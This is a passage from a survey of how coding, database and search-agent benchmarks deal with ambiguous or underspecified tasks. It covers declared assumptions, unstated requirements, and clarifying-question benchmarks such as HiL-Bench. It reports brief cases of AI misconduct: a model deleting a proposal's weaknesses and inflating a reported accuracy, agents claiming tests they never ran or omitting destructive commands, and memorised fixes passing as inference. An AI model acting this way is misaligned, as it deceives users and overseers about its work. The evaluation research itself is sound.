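| The same, after training | 74.1% | 61.0% |
| Precision on clear questions, before training | 18.8% | 40.6% |
| The same, after training | 74.7% | 40.7% |
| Interpretations that fit their answers, by human check | 91.7% | 90.0% |

For the human check, three annotators read 172 pairs of interpretations and answers from 60 ambiguous questions and judged whether each interpretation explained its answer. They ignored whether the answer was correct, so the 90% figures mean that the interpretations accurately label the answers, not that the answers are right. An accurate label still helps when the answer is wrong, because the user can see at once that it isn't the one they wanted.

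GPT-5.4 found every valid answer to only 16.0% of the ambiguous Ambrosia questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 14.5%. Both had only a prompt, while the small model had trained on questions of the same kind, so the comparison shows the benefit of training more than a limit of large models. Stronger models have also appeared since. Some of the small model's skill transferred to AmbiQT, a dataset it hadn't trained on, where it found every valid answer to 49.1% of the questions.

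The results are weakest on Abg-CoQA's clear questions. Training left precision on these unchanged, and more than half of the model's answers to a typical clear question were spurious. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, giving too many plausible interpretations is better than silently committing to a wrong one. That may be true, but someone who asks a clear question then has to sort through unnecessary alternatives.

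### Declared assumptions

An agent can also pick one reading, tell the user which, and make the choice easy to reverse. For question 985, it could return the driver's name with a note that it searched all years together and can narrow the search to one year. The user gets a single answer, and the grader learns which reading to check it against.

*Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, must keep a thorough record of how it reads a problem. It writes down its interpretation, including definitions and conventions, before it derives anything. Each later step that relies on one of these choices points back to the entry. If a researcher rejects an assumption, the record shows which steps depend on it. The method can't help with choices that the system doesn't identify.

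Agents rarely flag their choice of reading unprompted. *Ambig-DS* (2026) gave data-science agents tasks with an essential choice left open, such as which column to predict, and scored their working and final answers separately. Some models' working identified the ambiguity, but at most 4% of any model's final answers marked the choice as something the user could override.

How much credit an agent deserves for declaring an assumption is disputed. Pu and colleagues flag an agent for false confidence if it states an assumption without seeking validation when the uncertainty calls for it. On the view that every defensible reading should pass, this is too harsh when a mistake is easy to correct. Full credit makes sense if the reading is defensible, the work is correct on that reading, and the user can see the choice and easily change it. Partial credit makes sense if the agent mentions its assumption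 only in a log, or if switching would force the user to discard hours of work. If a file in the environment had already settled the question, the declaration should earn no credit, because the agent has only stated a mistaken assumption.

Stating an assumption is, on its own, poor evidence of good work. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave the questions to three agents that search the web and write long reports. In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from runs that showed no sign of noticing that a detail was missing. Stating the assumption probably didn't cause the loss. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large.

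*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) reports on agents that turn engineering briefs into formal specifications. In one condition, the agent's notes mentioned an assumption in five of six wrong specifications and 19 of 41 right ones. Specifications with such a note were therefore wrong about 21% of the time, compared with about 4% for those without one. A reviewer should look at the notes first, but a grader that failed every specification with such a note would reject mostly good work, and one that passed them all would miss five of the six errors.

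### What the grader has to read

To credit a declared assumption, the grader has to read the agent's message to the user as well as the final state of the files or database. It also needs the record of the run, because a correct final state can result from a lucky guess. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents on websites with requests that refer to things in first-person images. On 28 tasks with an ambiguous request, its reviewers checked what the agent knew when it chose, in every run that ended with the right item. In 55 of the 64 successful runs by the models listed as Terra, Gemini and Doubao, the agent chose while at least two items still fitted the request. A grader that checked only the final state would give these runs the same score as runs in which the agent had found out which item was meant.

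The agent's own account can't replace that record. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked readers questions about the state of 37 coding tasks. Readers with the full record answered 92.7% correctly, compared with 52.0% for readers who had only the agents' reports. The most common cause was that the report mentioned something but didn't give enough detail. A user who sees "assumed the default settings" may have the same problem.

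A grader can automate part of the comparison. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) checks coding agents' statements against their changes on disk and their command logs. This catches agents that report passing tests they never ran or fail to mention a destructive command they did run. A similar check could show whether an agent that claims to have pooled all years did so.

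### Objections to accepting every reading

No author can think of every reading in advance. Rahman and Pokharel attribute 19.3% of their system's failures to annotations that didn't include every correct output. Even a grader's own tests can miss these gaps. In a case from *VerifierBench* (2026), a grader written by Qwen3.7 Plus passed all its own tests but rejected four of nine correct solutions. Those four left out a value that the tool's definition makes optional, but every successful example in the grader's tests included it.

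One reply is to read failed runs, as Bercovich does, and widen the grader whenever an agent finds another correct path. This works only if the agents try different paths. When Saparina and Lapata drew ten separate answers to each ambiguous Ambrosia question from their untrained model, without asking for alternatives, it never found all the valid answers to any question. Task authors therefore need to test several different models, and preferably people too. They can also tie tests to written requirements from the start. *GameEngineBench* did this for 1,032 of its 1,114 tests (*GameEngineBench*, 2026). When two experts reviewed 195 graded submissions, they recorded only three disagreements, which came from ambiguity in the specification and uncertainty about the behaviour.

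Accepting many answers also gives agents a reason to list them all. The text-matching rule that Badshah and Sajjad used as a baseline passes any response that contains a correct answer, so an agent could pass question 985 by naming every driver who raced in France. The obvious remedy is to measure precision. If an agent gives five answers and only two are valid, it may have perfect recall, but its precision is 40%. A stricter grader could fail any list that contains an indefensible answer.

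Precision can stay high when an agent gives a long list of valid answers, but the user then has to choose among them. A benchmark can limit the number of answers and require the agent to label each one and put its best guess first. Saparina and Lapata's limit of five covers most cases in their datasets, but about 7% of the questions in AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, have more than five interpretations, and one has 41. They suggest that a clarifying question may work better when there are that many interpretations.

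Listing a result for each reading doesn't work when the agent has to act. It can show two versions of a query, but it can't email only one of two people called Alex and also email both. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a user asks an agent running GPT-4.1 to share some notes with someone the user barely knows. The instruction doesn't specify the level of access, and the agent leaves it on "Full Access". A grader that accepts any permission setting would pass the agent.

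The reply is to accept several end states but count side effects when deciding which are defensible. Read-only access is a safe choice because the user can extend it later, whereas withdrawing full access won't undo changes the other person has already made. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) takes this approach to underspecified instructions for running software systems, and its scores reward agents more for staying within scope than for finishing the job. When no cautious version exists, the agent can prepare a draft and leave the last step to the user. Some actions should fail on any reading. In another example from *Just Do It!?*, GPT-5 was told to make sure a proposal got accepted, and it deleted the section on weaknesses and raised a reported accuracy from 37% to 95%.

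The hardest objection to answer is that a defensible result may still be useless. Kunievsky and Evans (2026) point out in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* that people judge a model by whether it gives them what they want, not what they typed. When Wen and colleagues removed the time, place or population from a research question, the reports met significantly fewer of the original requirements in most comparisons, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. Many of those reports may have been sound answers to a broader question, so a grader that accepts every defensible reading could pass them.

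Supporters can reply that an agent shouldn't lose marks for information it couldn't get. That is fair to the agent, but it doesn't help someone choosing which agent to use. A benchmark could serve both purposes by reporting two scores, one for results that follow any defensible reading and one for results that follow the intended reading. The difference would be the share of tasks on which the agent did competent work that the user would have to send back.

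## The view that agents should work out what was meant

Supporters of a third view care most about whether a result follows the intended reading. People who give instructions always leave things out, and a competent worker fills most of the gaps without help. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) connect this to an older idea from linguistics, that speakers say no more than they think the listener needs, and one from research on product quality, that customers never mention the features they take for granted.

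Deciding what a program has to handle is also a large part of a programmer's job, so a user who must write down every edge case before the agent can start has already done much of the work. Cognition's ideal coding agent takes an informal request, respects the constraints it implies, allows for the user's blind spots, and finishes without repeated corrections or clarifications. A grader that excuses agents for missing any unstated requirement gives the same score to an agent that looks for these requirements and one that doesn't, so it fails to measure a skill that users need.

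### A git clone that could change files outside its repository

Jonathan Gabor's *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?* illustrates the problem with a small case. Gabor asked GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write a minimal clone of git, a program that records successive versions of a project. The result passed some basic hidden tests that Gabor had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write.

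Gabor then looked more closely and found four issues. Two broke explicit instructions about switching between and comparing versions, so Gabor could simply add tests for those. Another seemed to be a defensible design choice. The last was that the program let users commit (record) and modify files outside the repository. Someone who switched to an older version of a project might overwrite an unrelated file elsewhere on the computer.

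The instructions didn't rule this out, so Gabor, who audits benchmarks, would call a test for it overly strict. A user who lost a file this way would still call the program bad. Adding the rule to the instructions would make the test fair, but Gabor shares Cognition's objection to prompts that leave the agent nothing to notice. Gabor would rather leave out whatever is obvious to a human developer and see which assumptions agents fail to make.

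A stronger model, GPT-5.2-codex, did better on average with the updated tests, but 75% of its runs had the same fault. Gabor ran it only "a couple times", so the 75% may be three runs out of four. Newer models have since appeared.

A commenter proposed a compromise in which the agent would get ordinary high-level instructions and a second model, the "manager", would hold a more specific description of the desired behaviour. The agent could question the manager, which would answer only if its description covered the point, and the grader could count the agent's questions. The commenter foresaw that the manager might reveal too much and that it could be hard to decide what counts as one question. *SWE-Clar* (2026) presents a similar benchmark, with 100 tasks based on paid jobs from the freelancing site Upwork and a client agent that knows the requirements. However, a manager can't help an agent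 that doesn't suspect anything is missing, such as one that never thinks about files outside the repository.

### Which unstated requirements are fair

Whether an unstated requirement is fair depends on where the agent could have learned of it. The agent might be able to work it out from the code, files and settings it can inspect. Any professional might assume it. Or it might be known only to the task's author.

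In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on recoverable requirements, using 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can wear one and listen to a podcast. If the agent only connected the AirPods, each person would hear one stereo channel, and the left earbud would be quieter because the phone's balance is set far to the right. The agent has to check the audio settings, switch to mono, centre the balance, and restart the podcast, which pauses when the audio switches to mono. The user mentions none of this, but the agent can find it all on the phone.

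The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 39.5%. Two experts had to agree that an agent could discover each requirement without tricks, and that the requirement reflected shared expectations instead of one author's habits. At least one leading model had to pass each scenario, which shows the scenarios were solvable, but at least one also had to fail it. During drafting, a model kept making scenarios harder until an agent failed or the attempts ran out. The pass rates therefore don't show how often agents would fail ordinary users.

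Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 partly failed runs in which the agent could have found the missing information. The agent often acted without checking for things like calendar conflicts or accessibility settings. A scorer can fairly count this as the agent's mistake, since the evidence was available and looking would have taken little effort.

Professional assumptions are harder to judge because the environment contains no evidence of them. In the case of Gabor's git clone, another commenter could imagine a reasonable developer leaving the safeguard out of a first version, especially without knowing what the program was for, and expected agents to do much better if told it was for a large business. This is a good objection, since Gabor did ask for a "minimal" program. But the size of the possible harm matters too. A first version can do without a rarely used command, but a tool that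 overwrites unrelated files may do damage the user can't undo. It seems fair to expect the agent to add the safeguard, or at least to warn that it is missing.

It is less clear that agents should have to infer professional taste. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents the first version of Cognition's benchmark, in which agents have to infer what a project's maintainer wants from the context a human contributor would have. One task asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING` to be used in every warning message. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning, then printed the other lines directly to the error stream. The output is the same either way, but this patch scores zero because it fails a blocking criterion, meaning one that would stop a maintainer from accepting the patch. The criterion has a good reason behind it, since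 a later change to `LOG_WARNING` might affect only the first line of the message. Still, a human contributor would probably get a review comment and fix the problem in a few minutes. Issues and pull requests often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, as OpenAI points out, and an agent with one attempt sees only the documents.

An agent can't fairly be expected to know details that exist only in the author's head, such as the function name `get_annotation`. Yao and colleagues found a less obvious case in a DeepSWE task involving a scrolling log window and a flag called `is_following_end`. If automatic scrolling is off and the window is at the end of the log, the flag could be true because the window is at the end, or false because the window won't follow new entries. The reference solution makes it false. All 30 runs that Yao and colleagues checked made it true,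 which is just as reasonable. DeepSWE's official tests don't check this case, but a test requiring false would have unfairly failed all 30.

A benchmark can require good judgement without requiring the agent to guess the task author's private choices. In FrontierCode, a language model adapts the tests to details of the agent's solution, such as function names and the wording of errors, so a patch that implements `get_annotation` under another name could pass. *AM-Bench* (2026) does the opposite by design, removing information from a task but still grading the agent against the full requirements, including those it never saw. This is a sensible way to measure how much the missing information lowers performance, but a low score doesn't show that the agent was careless.

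Yao and colleagues offer a more formal way to draw the line. Let A be the unstated behaviour that the author intends, and R the part of it that a reader can infer. The remainder is behaviour that the agent has no way of knowing about:

Δ = A \ R

Nobody can observe R directly, so Yao and colleagues use the tested models as readers. A model "skips" an unstated requirement if most of its passing runs on the task violate it. Yao and colleagues blame the prompt if more than half of the models skip the requirement. Otherwise, they blame the runs that violate it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE have underspecified prompts.

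The rule works well for `is_following_end`, but it might excuse the missing safeguard in the git clone case. GPT-5 mini left out the safeguard, and so did GPT-5.2-codex in most of its runs. If most other models did the same, the rule would attribute the omission to the prompt, even if the safeguard were obvious to a developer. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that agents may recognise a requirement but skip it because training rewards only what the tests check, or that many models may share the same misreading. Models' behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what professionals assume, and it would be better to ask professionals who haven't seen the reference solution.

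### Passing from memory

Agents sometimes pass tests that depend on details only the task's author knew, which can look like skill at inferring what people want. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its hidden tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for.

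GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows where it got the name. The model recalled that Django had an `edit_only` parameter, perhaps added in version 4.1 or 4.2, and noted that the code it was given might predate that change. It also expected hidden tests to check the new behaviour. According to OpenAI, the reasoning shows knowledge of Django's release notes. GPT-5.2 had remembered what the developers did rather than working out what they wanted from the task and the code.

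A grader that sees only the finished patch can't tell whether the agent remembered the fix or worked it out. OpenAI published the reasoning for one of the 31 tasks, so some of the other passes may have been good guesses. But it had GPT-5 question three other models over as many as 15 turns per task, and each reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

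Memory of this kind has some value, because a developer who knows Django's history might choose the same name. But it won't help with a company's private code, which has no public release notes. It can also make an agent look attentive when the requirement could have been worked out, because the agent might follow a project's conventions by remembering the accepted patch, without having read the neighbouring files.

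A benchmark meant to test inference therefore needs solutions that models haven't seen. Lu and colleagues don't plan to publish FrontierCode's tasks. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the patch that the project accepted, so reciting that patch is less likely to work. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that version 1.1 also gives zero to runs flagged for looking up sources that contain the solution.

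### Whether maintainers would merge the work

The people who maintain a software project decide which patches to merge into the main code. Their decisions offer a way to compare what the tests require with what people want.

Records of real merges are plentiful but hard to interpret. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that projects merged 57% of agents' pull requests for faster code and 65% of humans'. But the median time to merge was more than two and a half hours for humans and about two minutes for agents, which leaves little time for anyone to read the agents' code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that the agent's track record and the project's earlier merge rate were more useful than the content of a performance fix for predicting whether it was merged. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 pull requests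 from five coding agents. Failed tests and incomplete fixes were common among those that weren't merged, but so were workflow and timing problems.

Reviews done for research give clearer evidence. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general code quality. METR's own staff judged the code.

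For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR scored the models relative to that rate, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

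Unstated requirements account for only part of this shortfall. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, so they were wrong on any reading of the task, but the tests missed it. Others had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Yao and colleagues had an AI agent write new tests for requirements that a task stated or clearly implied, and kept only tests that the reference solution passed. Among patches by GPT-5.6 Sol that had passed SWE-bench Verified, 7.6% failed the new tests. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than the models in METR's study, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that many of the maintainers' objections were to problems that tests of behaviour don't detect.

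Benchmarks with longer tasks have a more basic problem, which is that their tests can pass agents that miss requirements written in the prompt. Yao and colleagues audited five benchmarks and found that 34.4% of passing runs failed the new tests. In DeepSWE, the share was 43.5%. Many of those agents had missed written requirements, which the benchmarks could have tested without asking anyone to infer anything.

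METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the original tests. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one of the issues. This counts against the view that unfair tests cause most failures, since a maintainer wouldn't care whether a helper function had the name the original author chose. But the sample is small, and these maintainers were strict. They rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, which also shows that one maintainer's opinion is an unreliable guide to what a project will accept.

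The agents in METR's study had one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems with code quality and project standards. If so, the agents were often able to write what the maintainers wanted but didn't realise what that was.

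## The view that agents should ask, and be tested on asking

When neither the instructions nor the environment shows what someone wanted, the agent may still be able to ask. A short reply would settle question 985, because its author knew whether the answer should be a name or an ID. Supporters of the fourth view want agents to ask in such cases and benchmarks to provide someone who can answer.

Most agent benchmarks give the agent nobody to ask. An agent that guesses at a missing detail passes if its guess matches the reference answer, while one that stops to ask gets no reply and fails, so guessing silently is the better strategy, however poor the guess. Even with someone there to answer, a grader that checks only the result would give a lucky guess the same score as a careful question. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, argue that benchmarks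 therefore favour agents that guess with confidence, and that the high scores then encourage companies to deploy them. They describe BIRD and SWE-bench as fully specified, which the audits contradict. This strengthens their argument, because it means these benchmarks have been rewarding lucky guesses. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench*, write that such an agent at work raises no error and flags no doubt, but delivers plausible output that is wrong.

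The other three views do little to help when details exist only in the user's head. An agent can get those details by asking, though this takes some of the user's time. Trinh and colleagues use the term "selective escalation" for the skill of recognising, partway through a task, that neither exploration nor inference will supply the missing information, and asking someone who knows more.

### How HiL-Bench works

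HiL-Bench, which Scale AI released in April 2026, has 300 tasks, half of them coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro and half database questions from BIRD. Its makers chose tasks that leading models could already solve. Annotators then planted three to five gaps, called blockers, in each task, 1,131 in total. They could edit the instruction, the code, the database and its documentation. Reviewers checked the result in five or six rounds.

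In 42% of the blockers, information is missing. One question asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East", since people draw the region's borders differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

Each blocker has an entry in a registry that the agent can't see. The entry describes the gap, gives its exact resolution, and lists questions an agent might ask about it. When the agent asks a question through a tool called `ask_human`, a fixed version of the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct compares the question with the registry. If the question targets a particular blocker, the tool returns the resolution. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". In the pit-stop task, an agent would get the threshold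 if it asked how many seconds count as quick, but not if it asked for general clarification.

Many of the gaps appear only once the agent has started work. To confirm this, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and `ask_human` but took away its tools for inspecting the database. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it had the tools. An agent that asks all its questions before it begins would miss most of the blockers.

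A task has to pass two checks before it enters the benchmark. Without `ask_human`, the reference models must solve it at most 5% of the time, which shows that guessing rarely works. With every resolution supplied in advance, at least one model's pass rate must come close to 90%, which shows that the gaps are the main obstacle. The second check also gives some protection against unfair tests like those auditors found in SWE-bench Pro, because even a fully informed agent would usually fail them.

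The annotators also had to make sure that nothing the agent could inspect would reveal how to resolve a blocker. In terms of Yao and colleagues' formula, every blocker belongs to Δ, the behaviour that no reader could infer. An agent can't work out the answer without asking, so the benchmark tests asking separately from inference, which supporters of the third view want to measure.

### How often agents asked, and how often they passed

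Trinh and colleagues gave each model three attempts at every task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure known as pass@3.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent decides whether to ask | Coding tasks, full information | Coding tasks, agent decides whether to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
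| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These are the revised figures from the paper's newest version, but its main text still gives the older maximums of 38% for database tasks and 12% for coding tasks. On either set of figures, the models lost more than half of their full-information score on database tasks and nearly all of it on coding tasks.

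The scores make the agents look less attentive than they were, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass and can often fail even if it finds most of them. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would find all four at least once on about 36% of tasks, which is close to its actual score of 39.3%.

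On coding tasks, no model found more than 37% of the blockers. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much general engineering practice that they fill gaps with customary choices without recognising them as gaps. Database questions depend more on local definitions, which makes missing information easier to spot. Three of the four models failed about a third of the coding tasks even with full information, so failure to ask doesn't explain every failed coding task.

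The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked only one question per database task on average, although these tasks have about four blockers each. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6, but only 36% of them were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model that explicitly reported when a task was infeasible, but it often submitted an answer despite evidence that it was wrong, even when it could have asked. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called `economic_resilience` to measure "stable economic conditions", even though the documentation stated that this column did not exist in the live database.

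### Stronger instructions and newer models

Developers usually run a model inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools and standing instructions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tried HiL-Bench tasks in four popular harnesses, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Three of the four had a built-in tool for asking the user questions, but the agents hardly used it. Some harnesses strongly discouraged or even blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to implementation, which works poorly for gaps that appear during the work.

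The team then added a written guide to asking, firmer system instructions and the `ask_human` tool. Codex's pass@3 rose from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code's rose only from 3% to 15%. Codex responded most to blunt orders, including a warning that it would fail the task if it didn't ask, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Such a large change from wording alone suggests that GPT-5.5 could already ask useful questions but tended not to.

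Claude Code responded more to a rule against filling gaps by inference ("even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough"). This rule suits HiL-Bench, where the code never contains the answer. In an ordinary project, the same rule would make an agent ask about things it could look up, which supporters of the third view would rightly count as a fault. The improvement shows that a firm instruction can get Claude Code to ask more, but not that Claude Code can tell which gaps need a question.

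Newer models have closed much of the gap. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7% across both kinds of task, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3%. The best models now do about as well when they have to ask as Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in the spring, did in the paper when it had full information (79.9%).

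The leaderboard and the paper aren't directly comparable, because some older models score higher on the leaderboard and Scale Labs doesn't explain why. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scores 38.3% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper. On the leaderboard alone, the top score is still more than double that of Claude Opus 4.6, but progress has been uneven. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5.

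The system prompt for these runs tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and instructs it to ask when the environment can't resolve something. The scores therefore show how well agents ask when invited to. Users often don't mention that they are available, and the default harnesses in *HiL-Dynamics* suggest that agents may then ask much less.

### Searching more instead of asking

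When a request to a search agent is unclear, running another search is a poor substitute for asking, as two benchmarks show. *INTERACTCOMP* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions in English and Chinese, each with an obscure intended answer and a familiar alternative. Each question mentions only features that the two answers share. One describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a fast projectile while the other side spreads out to intercept it. Baseball seems to fit, but the intended answer is Hornussen, a Swiss game in which players strike a puck with a long rod and defenders block it with wooden boards.

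The agent can search the web, give an answer, or ask a simulated user a question. GPT-4o plays the user, who knows the distinguishing details but replies only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Annotators checked that the first five pages of Google results didn't settle the question. They also revised any question that at least two of three test models could answer by searching alone.

GPT-5, the best of 17 models, answered 13.7% of the questions correctly. When Deng and colleagues supplied the hidden details, GPT-5 got 67.9% right and OpenAI's o3 got 71.5%. GPT-5 scored 7.6% from memory, and web search with nobody to ask raised that only slightly, to 9.5%.

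Deng and colleagues then varied how much the agents interacted, using a sample of 50 questions. When they raised the limit from 5 rounds to 20, GPT-5 still asked only 1.9 questions per task, up from 1.1, and its accuracy rose from 14% to 20%. When they required it to ask eight questions before answering, its accuracy doubled to 40%. Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly under such a requirement, and GPT-4o-mini got worse. In the main test, GPT-4o-mini had used 74% of its rounds to ask questions but answered only 7.1% of the tasks correctly, so asking more questions doesn't help if the questions are poor.

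Two features of this benchmark make it harsher than an ordinary conversation. The agent's instructions forbid it to ask the user to confirm a named candidate, so it can't ask "Do you mean baseball?", as a person probably would first. The intended answer is also always the less familiar one. Most people who describe something that sounds like baseball do mean baseball, so an agent that answers "baseball" has chosen a defensible reading, perhaps the likeliest one.

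*When Search Agents Should Ask*, by Tao, Deng and colleagues at Tencent (2026), presents DiscoBench, which covers longer searches. Each of its 211 questions, most of them in Chinese, requires a chain of searches, and the chains contain 463 ambiguous steps in total. At such a step, several people or things may fit the description, or the user may not have specified a version or a basis for ranking. Some steps contain a factual error instead. A wrong choice sends the later searches in the wrong direction. If the agent asks a suitable question, a simulated user, played by Gemini 3 Flash, gives it a clue.

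The best of 11 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of questions correctly when it wasn't warned that they might be ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.8% without a warning, 53.1% when the prompt told it to look out for ambiguity, and 81.0% when the ambiguities were removed. The warning raised the average for ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%, but Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse with it.

Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at the ambiguous steps. On average across nine models, agents that searched and then asked got past 93.4% of these steps, compared with 56.5% for agents that guessed directly and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly before guessing. Tao and colleagues think the repeated searchers had often noticed several candidates but failed to ask about them. Agents still needed search to find the candidates, though they could not use it to learn which one the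 user had in mind. Without search, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's score fell to 2.4%.

The agents decided when to keep searching, and they probably did so most at the hardest steps, so the difference between the two kinds of guessing may not mean that extra searching did harm. The advantage of asking is much too large to dismiss in the same way, though part of it comes from the design, because annotators wrote each clue to resolve the ambiguity.

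Noticing an ambiguity and asking a good question turned out to be separate skills. Qwen3.6-Max asked 0.07 questions per task, but about 95% of them were well targeted. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as many, but only 61% of its attempts at clarification got it to the next step.

### Gaps that only a question can close

HiL-Bench excludes blockers that an experienced developer could guess, such as the number of retries when three is customary. This makes sense in a test of asking, because if a guess worked half the time, a pass would be weak evidence that the agent had asked. But it also means that asking is right at every blocker, and guessing is almost certain to fail. Ordinary requests often have one likely reading, and the best response may be to follow it and tell the user. HiL-Bench's pass rates don't show whether an agent can recognise those cases.

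They also don't show whether an agent would refrain from asking questions when a task is complete, since every task has at least three blockers. Trinh and colleagues do report a second score, Ask-F1, which falls when an agent asks irrelevant questions. DiscoBench tests restraint more directly by mixing clear steps with ambiguous ones and recording needless questions at the clear steps.

Question 985 in its original form probably wouldn't qualify for HiL-Bench, because it has so few readings that an agent would guess the accepted one more than 5% of the time. Yet a user could settle it in a few words, and failures on questions like it started the argument about fairness.

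HiL-Bench also requires each blocker to have a single exact resolution. That suits a user who has a definite preference and forgot to mention it. But someone who asks about quick pit stops may have no threshold in mind, and might tell the agent to use whatever seems sensible. Several results would then satisfy the user, and a grader with one stored answer would reject most of them. Even when an agent can ask, the grader still needs to accept more than one reading if the user has no preference between them.

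These choices limit how far the results apply to everyday use. Annotators planted an average of 3.8 gaps in each task, and nobody knows how many an ordinary request contains. The pass rates are good evidence of what agents do when only a question will help, but not of how often agents fail users in practice.

### Simulated users and real ones

All three benchmarks simulate the user with a language model that replies at once. A real user may take hours, so the agent has to decide whether to wait, work on something else, or proceed on an assumption it can undo later. None of these benchmarks tests that decision. Real users also misread questions, contradict what they said earlier, or give wrong answers. In HiL-Bench, every resolution is correct and final, so an agent loses nothing by accepting it without checking. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may lack the variety,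 noise and unpredictability of real people.

In other ways a simulated user is less helpful than a person. If an agent working on question 985 asked "Which year, and do you want the name or the ID?", most people would answer both parts. HiL-Bench's tool matches each question to at most one blocker, so if the year and the output format were separate blockers, the agent would get only one answer. The tool also rejects questions it classifies as too broad, whereas a colleague might ask what the agent was unsure about.

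The `ask_human` tool also sometimes rejects good questions. On a set of human-labelled questions, the model behind it recognised 91% of the relevant ones. At that rate, an agent that asked one good question about each of four blockers would get all four answers only about 69% of the time. The agent could rephrase a rejected question, but the reply "irrelevant question" doesn't indicate that the question was close, and might lead the agent to conclude that the detail doesn't matter. Trinh and colleagues put more weight on the tool's precision, which was 97%, because they say rejecting valid questions would undermine the benchmark. But wrongly rejected questions lower the 91% figure, not precision, which is the share of accepted questions that were relevant.

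The case for simulated users is that they make comparisons between agents fair. With human volunteers, one agent might get a patient expert and another someone in a hurry, and nobody could repeat the test exactly. A fixed model and a fixed registry give every agent the same simulated user. Benchmark designers could add scripted delays, partial answers and mistakes while keeping most of this advantage.

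Realistic replies will matter more as these tests spread to other fields. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) introduces SG-LegalClarify, a set of 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law that tests, among other things, whether models recognise ambiguity. A programmer's client can usually say what the program should do, but someone with a legal problem may not know which facts matter, or may remember them wrongly. A good adviser therefore has to ask follow-up questions and sometimes doubt the reply.

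## How auditors tell a defensible reading from an agent's mistake

All four views require someone to decide whether an agent's reading was defensible or wrong. Without that decision, maintainers don't know which tasks to repair or which alternatives a grader should pass, and nobody can say when an agent should have worked out a detail itself or asked about it. Auditors now make this decision for thousands of tasks, and some have written down their rules.

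### The standards in use

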